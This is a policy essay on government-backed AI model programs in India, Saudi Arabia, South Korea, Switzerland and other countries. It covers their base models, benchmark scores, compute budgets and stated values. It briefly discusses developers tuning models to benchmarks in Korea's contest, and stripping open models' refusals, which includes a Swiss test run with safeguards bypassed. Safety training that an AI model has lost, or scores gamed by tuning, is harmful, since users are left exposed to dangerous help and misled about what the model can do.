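The Indian state sponsors Sarvam's model training and is also the company's customer and business partner. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, is working with Sarvam on voice services and fraud detection inside its own secure facilities. The states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu are planning AI data centers with the company.

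Sarvam still makes its own commercial choices. It rents out other developers' open-weight models on chips it procured privately, which some critics see as a departure from its founding purpose. Kumar replied that many Indian firms need to keep their data in the country, regardless of who built the model. In July, the company announced plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Everything it has released since is smaller. On November 22, it replaced the weights of its 105-billion-parameter model with an improved version, which it classes as a cheap, lightweight model.

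BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, received the largest award in the program, four times as much support as Sarvam. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* puts the award at $112 million. BharatGen aims to build models of up to a trillion parameters. Its first large model, Param2, has 17 billion, but the award also covers years of further work, so it would be unfair to judge the spending by that model's size. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) reports that the model was trained on about 22 trillion tokens and that its license forbids commercial use. Indian businesses may therefore build freely on the model from Sarvam, a private company, but not on the publicly funded consortium's.

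In November 2026, BharatGen appointed an eight-member advisory board as it prepared Param2 for wider use. Kanchwala reports in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* that the members include two former military deputy chiefs and that the board can advise on governance but cannot make decisions.

The newest Indian model is Chariot-1, a suite containing a language model and a speech generator, which the IT ministry launched on November 26, 2026. Many Indian scripts have matching letters for the same sounds, but an ordinary language model treats each script as a separate set of symbols. Chariot's most interesting feature, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that what a model learns from Hindi text can help it with Bengali. A large foreign company has little reason to do this kind of work first. IANS's *Govt launches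 indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) gives the developer's results: up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's system needs for Indian text, and a 5 to 8 percent gain in performance for the same amount of computing.

India's government supports 20 model proposals, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones, and the IT minister told Parliament in July that five had been released to the public, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*.

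### HUMAIN, a state-owned company

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up HUMAIN in May 2025. Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister, chairs HUMAIN's board. The company's business ranges from data centers to chatbots. Because the state owns it, ministers don't have to negotiate grants with it.

HUMAIN began with ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that it took over from the state data authority. In August 2025, it launched a chatbot based on the 34-billion-parameter version. In a statement published by HUMAIN, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, called the technology "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudi talent". Consensus Drift lists ALLaM among the projects built on Meta's Llama. Both can be true, since adapting a model takes skill, but Amin's description omits the American contribution.

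HUMAIN was more open about the foreign help with its next model. On September 3, 2026, it presented humain-m3, which it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. The developers continued training the MiniMax-M3 line of models on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3 "becomes a citizen" of Saudi Arabia* (2026, in Chinese) notes that the Saudi model was released only three months after its Chinese base. On seven Arabic tests that HUMAIN chose, humain-m3 scored an average of about 9 percentage points higher than its base. A government with money can evidently buy a large and respectable model within a few months, without first training a generation of engineers.

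Responsibility is harder to place here than in the Swiss or Indian cases. MiniMax built the model, the Saudi state company HUMAIN ordered it and offers it to users, and the planned license is MiniMax's. The timing is also odd from a safety point of view, because outside researchers and developers could use the model before its safety training was finished. GDN Online reports that HUMAIN opened a research preview at once and planned to release the weights in October, after "completion of safety training and alignment". The company can withdraw a preview that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall released weights, so it is right to hold them back until the safety training is done.

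Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major partnerships with American technology companies, so the MiniMax deal doesn't mean it has chosen China's side. Gordon suggests that sovereignty in AI may be more a matter of choice than of control, and Saudi Arabia fits that description well. It still needs a supplier, but its ability to change suppliers is a real form of independence.

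### Which base models the others use

Most governments that want a model start from a foreign one. Meta's Llama is the most common base, used in 14 of the 25 projects that CNAS could trace to a named model. Those 14 include Latam-GPT, Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma are tied for second. The counts overlap because some projects use several bases. About 60 percent of the foreign bases are American.

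Llama may no longer be in the lead, however. Chavez had already counted 14 projects using it in January, when 23 projects disclosed a base. If the two counts are comparable, no additional project adopted Llama in the first half of 2026. Mistral's growth stopped earlier. Consensus Drift dates the last new project on a Mistral base to February 2025, when Poland announced PLLuM, although Morocco has since agreed to develop models with the company. In Europe, new projects increasingly trained models from scratch in 2025, including those of Switzerland, Spain and the OpenEuroLLM consortium.

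More sovereign AI projects are building on Chinese models. Before 2025, only Singapore's SEA-LION project used Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two projects in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the Emirates then adopted it in 2025, one each quarter. The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out just months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data center project with American companies. By mid-2026, CNAS had found six countries with sovereign models built on Chinese ones. Five, including Egypt, used Qwen. Kazakhstan built AlemLLM with direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a model that isn't public. Saudi Arabia's later deal with MiniMax brings the total to at least seven.

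The Kazakh arrangement is harder for outsiders to examine than the others if AlemLLM's base model is indeed private. When a Thai team adapts Qwen, anyone can download the same base and compare the two models to see how the adaptation affected Qwen's safety training. With AlemLLM, outsiders could examine only the finished model, and Kazakhstan would depend on 01.AI for knowledge of how the base was made.

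The other route is to train a model from scratch. CNAS says from-scratch models make up about 40 percent of all model projects, a new high, and that their number has roughly doubled every year. Its index page lists 21 such projects out of about 63, which is a third. The two figures may use different definitions or exclude different unclear cases. The discrepancy doesn't change the upward trend, which CNAS attributes to fear of being cut off by foreign providers. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so most are small by current standards.

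Meta's decision not to open-source its new model, Muse Spark, for safety reasons may push more countries onto that route. In 2026 the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Consensus Drift recounts that in Meta's tests, the model's chemical and biological capabilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied. Alibaba has also signaled that it will release less of its best work, so open releases could end for both of the model families that have supplied many sovereign projects.

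Governments that built on Llama can keep using the old versions indefinitely. Those that want something better will have to switch to Gemma, Mistral or a model from a Chinese developer that still publishes its weights, or train their own. If they choose a model whose developer tests less carefully than Meta did, part of the safety benefit of Meta's restraint is lost. This doesn't justify publishing a model with dangerous biological skills, since an open release would give everyone those skills at once. But a base-model supplier's safety policy does affect dozens of public programs whose governments had no part in writing it.

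## How close are state-backed models to the frontier?

CNAS concluded in August 2026 that all the sovereign models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier of capabilities". It compared them by size. Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, while most of the sovereign models have fewer than 70 billion. Size is a crude measure of capability, since a well-trained small model can beat a badly trained large one. South Korea offers a better test, because its government aimed to match the world's leading models and then asked an outside company to measure the results.

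### The best score outside the United States and China

Artificial Analysis, a company in San Francisco, combines nine tests of an AI model into an index with a maximum of 100. According to *Is Motif's objection to the evaluation justified?* (Lee Seung-hyun, 2026, in Korean), the company runs every test itself instead of relying on developers' reports. Tasks that require many steps and the use of software tools make up 34 percent of the index, coding and scientific reasoning make up 24 percent each, and general abilities make up the remaining 18 percent.

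In August 2026, the company tested four Korean sovereign models at the science ministry's request. The index scores below come from *Upset in the global benchmark test of national AI models* (Seo, 2026, in Korean), and the totals come from the results the ministry later published for its own contest.

| Team | Model | Artificial Analysis index | Ministry's total score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
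| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |

According to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026), the ministry said Motif 3 ranked 10th in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. If so, a Korean startup with a small research staff outranked every model on the index from France, Canada, India and the Gulf.

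A model in tenth place can still be "far behind" the frontier, because a rank shows how many models are better, not how much better they are. This ranking also dates from mid-August. Ryu Je-myung, Korea's vice science minister, said that month that the gap to the top models had narrowed since the previous round. In October, Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies and named China's best open models as the level to aim for, which is fairly close to CNAS's view.

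The research organization Epoch AI also lists all four Korean models as "notable", but the label does not measure how far they are behind the leading models. Evidence on other countries' models is thinner. HUMAIN's own Arabic tests, for example, can show that its adaptation worked, but not how the resulting model compares with Motif 3 or an American model.

### South Korea's elimination contest

The Korean contest began in June 2025 with a goal of at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The comparison was with the newest models of the preceding six months, so a team that took a year to match the leaders of June 2025 would still have missed the target.

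The ministry chose five teams at the start. It lends each team chips, supplies data and removes the weakest team or teams at each stage. In January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Motif then won an extra selection to fill a vacant place.

In the second stage, in August, the ministry scored the four teams on benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring), the judgment of ten outside experts and the opinions of users. The teams averaged 22.5 out of 40 points on the benchmarks, 28.8 out of 35 from the experts and 17.6 out of 25 from the users. Ryu told reporters that no team reached 30 on the benchmarks, according to *120 billion won in chips for three "national AI" teams* (Ahn, 2026, in Korean).

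The benchmark average combines two very different results. The Artificial Analysis index was worth 25 of the 40 points, and tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean government body, were worth the other 15. The business daily Money Today (2026) reports an average of 9.48 points on the index, which leaves about 13 for the NIA tests. The models therefore earned 38 percent of the available points on the international index and about 87 percent on the domestic tests.

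Some of that difference may reflect real strength in Korean, because the NIA tests cover Korean and the index covers only English. But the four teams' NIA scores all fell between 12.7 and 13.4 out of 15. Scores this close barely distinguish the teams, and they are weak evidence of how far the teams' models are from the best foreign ones.

Motif led on the index but was eliminated. It ranked last with both the experts, who gave it 27.1 points, and the users, who gave it 14.1. The ministry said the model was technically outstanding but weaker in usability. The users included 185 members of the public, whose votes were worth 10 points and, according to Ryu, did not affect who was eliminated.

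The ministry at first withheld the detailed scores, saying they could harm the companies. Motif accepted the decision, but nine days later it filed an objection and demanded the scores (*Motif reverses its acceptance after nine days*, Yoo Sun-hee, 2026, in Korean). The ministry then published them in full on the evening of August 27.

Motif complained that the contest's scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4 points. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended this as a sensible correction because gaps on the index are hard to interpret. Edaily, another business daily, shows that the lead shrank only because each team's index score was divided by four, as the 100-point index was worth 25 points in the contest.

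Motif's disagreement was therefore about how much the index should count. A quarter of the total seems low for finding the team most likely to reach the frontier, but reasonable for finding a model that Korean companies and ministries would use. The government wanted both and never clearly said which mattered more. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, conceded in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

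### The dispute over tuning to the tests

People also disputed whether the index scores were genuine. In July an American data company, AfterQuery, approached the Korean teams around the time of a machine-learning conference in Korea. People in the industry said it had offered data and methods that could raise scores on particular benchmarks. Training a model narrowly for a test, known as "benchmaxxing", can raise its score without improving its ability as much.

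The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting (learning the test instead of the skill), so the ministry made no deduction. Critics quoted in *Ministry considers changes to the third evaluation* (Seo, 2026, in Korean) replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, so it can't tell what data the developer used. Lee Seung-hyun writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied doing any special training to raise its score, and nobody has established that it cheated.

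Motif's score is probably slightly inflated, but the dispute is a weak reason to disregard it. Two of the surviving teams called for benchmarks to count for less in the next round, and every surviving team had scored at least 10 points below Motif on the index. American and Chinese developers are also tempted to tune their models to the index, because they advertise their results on it when they launch a model. If most developers do this to some extent, the ranking will be more trustworthy than the scores.

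### Whether safety counted

Safety counted for very little in the second stage. It was one of seven areas in the NIA tests, alongside mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the areas had equal weight, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100, and safety and reliability together were worth about 4.

The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index cover areas including banking tasks, physics and programming. One measures how often a model invents facts, but none assesses whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The ministry did praise LG's model for reliability and risk management, so the evaluators gave those qualities some credit.

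However, safety could not have decided which team was eliminated. Motif missed third place by 3.2 points, while only 0.7 points separated the best and worst teams across all the NIA tests. Closing that 0.7-point gap would not have saved Motif, even if safety accounted for all of it. A team trying to avoid elimination had much more to gain from making its service smoother than from improving its tests for dangerous abilities.

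### The three teams still in the contest

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are now in the third stage, which runs until the end of January 2027. The ministry plans to choose two of them in mid-February and support both through the end of 2027. Each team gets about 1,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, up from 768 in the first half of 2026.

LG scored highest on the first stage's benchmarks, with 33.6 points out of 40, but then came last of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of AI research at LG, attributed the slower progress to a deliberate jump in the model's size. Lim argued in *LG, SKT and Upstage clear the second hurdle* (Ahn and Seo, 2026, in Korean) that small models alone can't close the gap with big foreign companies. SK Telecom has also scaled up, from 519 billion parameters in A.X K1 to 688 billion in A.X K2. Upstage, a startup, has put its model into the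 internet portal Daum and is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI.

### The frontier program

By the autumn the government doubted that another round of the same contest would be enough. Vice minister Ryu said the ministry had asked companies and experts whether more chips and more competition could close the gap, and they answered that the country had to concentrate its resources. In *Ryu: the national model project will continue, with frontier AI alongside* (Ahn, 2026, in Korean), Ryu said that about 1,000 chips per team was not enough to keep up with frontier models.

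The ministry's solution is a second, separate program, due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won of public money. The ministry's September budget plan (Seo, 2026, in Korean) set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation, which is newer than the B200, and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data. Companies must match the state's investment with private money.

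The ministry first planned to give this work to the two winners of the existing contest. Bae told a parliamentary hearing on October 23 that giving chosen companies 10,000 chips or more, instead of 1,000, would have looked like favoritism. The ministry therefore opened the program to new applicants and decided to take a stake in the developer instead of awarding a grant. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the expected private share at 11 trillion won and warned that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could become a privileged monopoly, according to *Bae: frontier AI was not a presidential order* (Seo, 2026, in Korean). Bae replied that the ministry had not decided whether to create a new company.

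The South Korean government has become less ambitious about performance while spending far more. *Government to open its frontier AI call in December* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, in Korean) reports that Ryu dismissed the old standard of 95 percent as vague and that the ministry is working with experts on a more concrete target. Aiming for the level of China's best open models is more realistic than aiming for that of the American leaders, but that level keeps rising. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy center at Gachon University, as saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

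The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2, removing the program's main political obstacle. According to *National Assembly passes record budget* (Park Yun-ho, 2026, in Korean), the parties agreed to create the fund that will pay for the program but cut the fund's planned spending by 6.4 trillion won. The frontier program seems to have lost little of its funding. *Science ministry's budget set at 29.7 trillion won* (Park Soo-hyung, 2026, in Korean) reports 4.6 trillion won for the chips, data and talent needed to start on a top-tier model, compared with about 4.68 trillion in the September plan. The ministry plans to invite applications this month and choose the recipients in February at the earliest.

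### What 4.7 trillion won could buy

A.X K1, with 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's, which is 10^26. Whether the new money could take a Korean model past the higher figure depends on four assumptions:

- Price: 40 million won to rent one B200 for six months. A ministry official gave the cost for 1,000 chips as about 40 billion won.
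- Speed: 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip, roughly its rated maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.
- Efficiency: 40 percent of that maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.
- Duration: six months of continuous use, or about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds.

One rented chip would then perform

0.4 × (2.25 × 10^15) × (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

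Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 7,000 B200 chips for six months and cost roughly 280 billion won, or 6 percent of the program's 4.7 trillion won budget. If the state spent the entire budget on renting B200s, it could buy about 1.7 × 10^27 operations. Developers use much of their computing for experiments, failed runs and smaller models, but a final run with a tenth of that total would still pass the threshold.

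The rental price in the first estimate could be wrong without changing the answer. Under another Korean program, officials expect 250 billion won to cover about 2,000 B200s for a year, plus other costs. Even if all of it went to chips, the price per chip would be about 56 percent higher than in the first estimate, and 10^26 operations would cost around 440 billion won.

The government plans to buy 10,000 newer Vera Rubin chips at about 385 million won each, including any equipment and services that come with them. If each chip were only as fast as a B200, which is almost certainly too pessimistic, all 10,000 together would reach the EU's threshold in 13 days and California's in about 129. If they were twice as fast, they would reach California's in about 64 days.

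The hardware would be sufficient, but a developer would also need a model and a dataset large enough to use it. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take almost 10^26 operations. That is about twelve times A.X K1's active parameters and four times its training data. The trillion tokens in the budget would cover only a small part of the dataset. A developer aiming to match Chinese open models might also decide that a smaller run was enough.

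Under the same assumptions, a team in the current contest with 1,000 B200s for six months has access to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold at which EU regulators presume systemic risk. To cross it, the team would have to spend about 70 percent of its chip time on a single model, which is unlikely unless it added chips of its own. SK Telecom and LG are large enough to add them. A Korean model could therefore cross the threshold before the frontier program has produced anything.

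### What a model below the frontier is good for

Most work doesn't require the world's best model. Minister Bae made this argument in September, when reports suggested that the government might drop the original contest, writing that industry needs AI that suits each field in cost, speed, security and specialization. A factory that wants to search its maintenance records in Korean may care more about keeping them on its own machines than about whether the model can do advanced physics.

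The Korean state is also creating demand for models at this level. It chose groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to offer the public a free chatbot and other services built on Korean models. Officials say next year's budget of 250 billion won will support about 10 million users a day. If the service works, many people will benefit from models that rank well below the leaders.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two programs can coexist. Lee argues that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will probably choose it over the models from the first contest. This may well be true for difficult work, where mistakes have serious consequences. The argument is less convincing for the chatbot, because a larger model usually costs more to run and the ministry has to pay for millions of conversations a day.

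### Why less compute doesn't always mean less risk

Regulators can reasonably use training compute to decide which models to examine first, but it does not reliably rank models by danger. One reason is that data and training methods can matter as much as size, and a count of operations doesn't measure them. In the Korean results, LG's greatly enlarged model came last on the Artificial Analysis index, while two startups beat two of the country's largest companies. The count is even less informative for an adapted model. HUMAIN's model inherited the abilities of a large Chinese model, to which its trillion tokens of Arabic were a small addition.

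Some dangerous skills are also narrow. A developer can take a middling general model and train it intensively on software vulnerabilities. South Korea intends to make its cybersecurity model this way. Such a model might still be mediocre at law or physics and rank low on a general index. In Anthropic's tests after the June export order, several weaker models matched Fable 5 at the task that had prompted the order.

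An attacker may get more help from a weaker model with downloadable weights than from a stronger one whose developer screens every request. Motif 3's tenth-place ranking does not measure how easily someone could remove its safety training.

The most relevant comparison for South Korea's next model may be with what anyone can already download. If the frontier program meets its stated aim and releases a model about as capable as China's best open ones, attackers will gain little they could not already get, as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their weights. If more of those developers hold back their best work, as Alibaba has signaled it will, an open Korean model that only matched the Chinese ones could become one of the most capable available for download, even if Korean developers had moved no closer to the American frontier.

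## What values do the programs say their models should serve?

Sovereign AI programs make their most specific promises about language and law, and their vaguest about severe harm. Some also promise transparency, and a few set political norms. Some of these differences matter more for safety coordination than others. Two developers who disagree about national history can still follow the same rule on biological weapons, but a government that controls what a model says about politics may have reasons to keep outside testers from examining it.

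### What the programs promise

The Swiss developers set out their model's values in the Swiss AI Charter, published in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Its 11 articles are based on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism. Most would suit a chatbot in any country, since they ask for accurate, courteous answers that admit uncertainty. Under Article 7, which is more recognizably Swiss, the model should build consensus, prefer local and decentralized solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". These are mild political preferences, but people who favor radical change could fairly object to them.

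The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check and had an opinion, an average of 97 percent said yes. This is weak evidence that the values are specifically Swiss, because few people anywhere would object to clear and accurate answers. When the respondents ranked the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin, and Article 7 was among the lower ones. They seem to have cared more about the assistant being accurate than about it being Swiss.

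The Swiss commitment to lawfulness is mostly about training data. The team respected opt-outs from AI crawling and filtered out personal information. It did both partly to comply with the data provisions of the EU AI Act, although Switzerland is not in the EU.

South Korea's program has no equivalent of the charter among its main documents, and its values are spread across many of them. The science ministry planned to judge the 15 consortia that applied to build national models in 2025 on performance, openness and impact on the wider industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. None of these criteria concerns how a model should behave. *Korea Launches 'K-AI' Project with Five Domestic Consortiums to Build Sovereign AI*, from KOCCA, the state agency for creative content, describes the goal as models "tailored to Korean language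 and culture". The 12 strategic areas in South Korea's national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 include becoming a cultural power through AI and becoming a defense power through AI.

Korean officials are more exact about data. In August 2026 the science ministry requested recorded lectures for training the national models (*Second Call for Shared Training Data*, 2026, in Korean). Bidders must prove that they hold the rights, protect personal data and have a plan to exclude unethical content. Proof of rights is worth up to 15 of the 100 evaluation points, and legal and ethical safeguards are worth 10. Bidders must also mask faces, license plates and matters of national security. The lectures cover subjects including chemistry and life sciences, but the list of requirements has no item for hazardous technical knowledge. The omission probably does little harm, since recorded lectures are unlikely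 to contain instructions for making weapons, but it suggests that officials checking training data think first of ownership and privacy.

Chavez reports that Singapore's SEA-LION developers objected to a "West Coast American bias" in American models and to what they saw as those models' "woke" character. For their own models, they commit to covering 11 Southeast Asian languages. Spain's national program likewise covers Spanish and the country's other official languages, such as Basque. Some European developers also claim to serve "European values" by using training techniques that protect privacy, so serving those values is fairly close to obeying European law.

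In India, the public case for national models centers on language, and it is less clear who should settle moral questions. *Sovereign AI* points out that the national government owns the computing and sets AI policy, while cultural acceptability is often a matter for the states. The paper nevertheless reduces sovereignty to a weighted sum,

S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N,

in which the letters stand for data, computing, control over models, and "normative alignment", meaning how well AI reflects local languages, values and priorities. Alignment rises with spending, though each extra rupee adds less than the one before. This works for language, since a government can buy more Tamil text. But money can't settle a disagreement between Chennai and New Delhi about what the model should answer.

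HUMAIN has stressed Arabic and Saudi talent. It promised safety training for humain-m3 but did not specify which harms the training would cover. By late 2024, the United Arab Emirates had trained its early models, the Falcon family, from scratch on mostly English sources, so fidelity to Arabic culture can hardly have been their main purpose.

Chinese law goes much further than any of these statements, because it requires companies offering chatbots in China to make them adhere to "core socialist" values. The Swiss charter is voluntary, and anyone who dislikes it can download Apertus and train it differently.

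In the table, "none" means that the document contains no such commitment, and a dash means there is no firm evidence either way.

| Document or statement | Language and culture | Lawfulness | Transparency | Religious or political norms | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: charter and report on Apertus | Over 1,800 languages, including Romansh | Opt-outs, licenses, personal data | Weights, code and data recipe | Neutrality, consensus, decentralization; no religious norm | Human control; spot tests on weapons |
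| South Korea: report on A.X K2 | Korean language and culture | Masking of personal data | Open weights | None in its account of training | Illegal activity, but not weapons by name |
| South Korea: report on K-EXAONE | Korean and five other languages | Legal review of data | Open weights | "Korean sensitivity" as a test category | "Future risk" as a test category |
| South Korea: call for training data | None | Copyright, privacy, ethics | None | None | None |
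| Singapore: SEA-LION statements | 11 regional languages | – | Open weights | Objection to "woke" models | – |
| India: aims of the IndiaAI Mission | Indian languages and context | – | Open tools | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN statements | Arabic | – | Open weights planned | – | Safety training, scope unstated |
| Spain: aims of the national models | Spanish, Basque and others | – | Open release planned | – | – |
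| China: law on chatbots | – | – | – | "Core socialist" values | – |

The two K-EXAONE test categories come from a safety test that LG wrote. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)* lists them alongside "universal human values" and "social safety".

The documents cover severe harm least. SK Telecom lists insults, adult content, illegal activity, hate and bias among the topics its safety training covers, all of which a company selling a chatbot would want to prevent anyway. Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would presumably count as illegal activity, but a developer that doesn't name a danger may not test for it.

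### How a value gets into a model

A value can enter a model through its training data, written principles, examples and ratings of answers, or the rules and filters around the finished service.

A model learns what people usually say about a subject from its training text, so the mix of languages affects the model before anyone writes rules for it. SK Telecom used 3.68 trillion tokens of English web text and 1.12 trillion of Korean in the first stage of training A.X K2, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The company used about 80 percent of the Korean web text it had collected but only 40 percent of the English, so it had little room to make the mix more Korean. The largest English source was a collection published by NVIDIA.

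Governments can help with a shortage like this. *2025 Project to Build AI Training Data from Broadcast Video* (2025, in Korean) is a call to turn broadcasters' archives into training data for Korean models. A public data agency also supplied some of the text LG used to improve its model's Korean, according to LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026).

Developers write principles and turn them into example answers. SK Telecom sorts each safety question into one of 50 combinations of subject area and task, then uses the matching safety rules to generate an example answer. Its roughly 83,000 safety examples made up less than 1 percent of the nine million it used for fine-tuning. The Swiss team had 226 questions and answers about its charter, out of 4.2 million examples.

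The charter had more influence at the next step, when the developers trained the model on rated answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues first used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to separate about 73,000 ideologically controversial prompts from 381,000 others. For the controversial ones, they gave Qwen the full charter and told it to rate each answer from 1 to 9 without explaining itself. The score was an average weighted by the probability that Qwen assigned to each number:

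score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9).

If Qwen gave a 60 percent probability to 7 and 40 percent to 8, the answer scored 7.4. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to refine their order.

The team next compared each answer with ten that Apertus itself had written to the same prompt:

reward = (number of the ten that rank no higher) ÷ 10.

An answer that matched or beat eight of the ten received a reward of 0.8. Training then made high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model. Repeating this over tens of thousands of prompts can make the model follow a two-page charter habitually.

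Qwen's labels for the prompts matched human labels 73 percent of the time, and the human volunteers agreed unanimously on only about half of the prompts. If Qwen mislabeled a political question as technical, a general-purpose rating model scored the answers without using the charter.

Refusal rules and filters come last. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, and whoever runs the service can add instructions or a classifier like the one Anthropic put on Fable 5. The Swiss team recommends standing instructions for Apertus that summarize the charter and require it to write German without the letter ß, as the Swiss do. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete these instructions.

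People can also remove an open model's refusals, so the Swiss team didn't rely on refusals to keep Apertus from helping with weapons. It tested the model with its safeguards bypassed and got fragments of instructions, but nothing more useful than what other quickly accessible sources provide. This is a sensible way to test an open model, but the reassuring result depends on the limits of Apertus's knowledge, so it would not carry over to a more capable successor.

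### What a program inherits

A program that starts from a foreign base model controls only the later steps. It can add training text, write new rules, rate answers and filter the service, but the original developer has already chosen most of the data and trained the model on its own idea of a good answer. Singapore's developers have complained about American bias, yet they built SEA-LION on American models and later on Qwen. Each new base brings different norms, whether or not anyone in Singapore chose it for its values. Similarly, Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN can add Arabic text and Saudi rules to humain-m3, but MiniMax developed the underlying model in China, which has its own legal requirements for chatbots. Finding out how much of that influence survives further training requires testing the finished model.

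South Korea tried to avoid such inheritance. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud from its contest in January 2026 because of the weights of an encoder, a component that turns inputs such as images into a form the language model can use. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the ministry judged that the weights did not meet its sovereignty requirement.

That rule covers borrowed parameters, but a Korean model trained from scratch can still learn from a foreign model what a good answer looks like. To rate A.X K2's answers for training, SK Telecom had another model compare them with reference answers from "a strong external model", which it doesn't name. It also used other developers' open models to generate some of the training text. The ministry's call for lectures bars suppliers from offering data expanded with tools such as ChatGPT, so officials evidently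 see some problem with machine-made text.

Apertus has the same weakness. Versions of Llama and Qwen wrote many of the sample answers, and Qwen rated how well they fit a Swiss charter. To check the ratings, the team had Qwen make good answers progressively worse and looked at whether its scores fell. This shows that Qwen can detect flaws it introduced, but not whether Swiss people would agree with its ratings. They probably would on most questions, since Chinese and Swiss readers would judge a rude or muddled answer in much the same way. I worry more about subjects such as Taiwan, where Qwen's standard of neutrality may reflect Chinese rules. The team could check this fairly cheaply by asking Swiss residents to rate a few hundred answers on those subjects.

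### Self-determination and censorship

Taiwan offers an example of why a country might want control over a model's values. In 2023 its national academy, Academia Sinica, released a test version of a language model for traditional Chinese. When someone asked for the date of National Day, the model gave China's, October 1, instead of Taiwan's, October 10. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of language models to make things up, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such mistakes worse. A Taiwanese school would have good reason to want a better model, and correcting the date poses no safety risk. Taiwan's government had a broader aim for a separate project, TAIDE, which it intended partly to counter the influence of Chinese chatbots.

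OpenAI's GPT-4 described ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) write in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that this answer prompted Korean efforts to build models reflecting "national historical truths". That phrase should concern historians in any country. Koreans can reasonably want a model that explains their country's case well, but Japan does claim the islands, and a model that denied this would misinform Korean students. A test category called "Korean sensitivity" could reward either explaining Korea's case or denying that Japan has a claim, depending on the grading instructions.

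China is the documented case of state control, because its law dictates the values that models must serve. For sovereign programs elsewhere, the worry rests mostly on motive and opportunity. Yew and colleagues cite a warning that projects sold as digital sovereignty may "disguise ambitions to intensify control through digital means". Chatham House sees concern in non-democracies about the political content of foreign models, which gives their governments a motive, and state ownership gives them an opportunity. The Saudi prime minister chairs HUMAIN's board, so the head of the government oversees the company that decides how its chatbot discusses that government. This isn't evidence that HUMAIN censors its models, but the company could best address the suspicion by publishing a content policy that outsiders could test.

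A seemingly harmless rule about illegal activity can also lead to censorship. Both the Swiss charter and SK Telecom's safety ratings cover illegal activity, which in a liberal democracy mostly means crimes that people almost everywhere condemn. In a country that bans insults to its ruler, the same rule could make a model refuse to write satire. Two governments could therefore sign the same safety commitment and train their models to behave quite differently.

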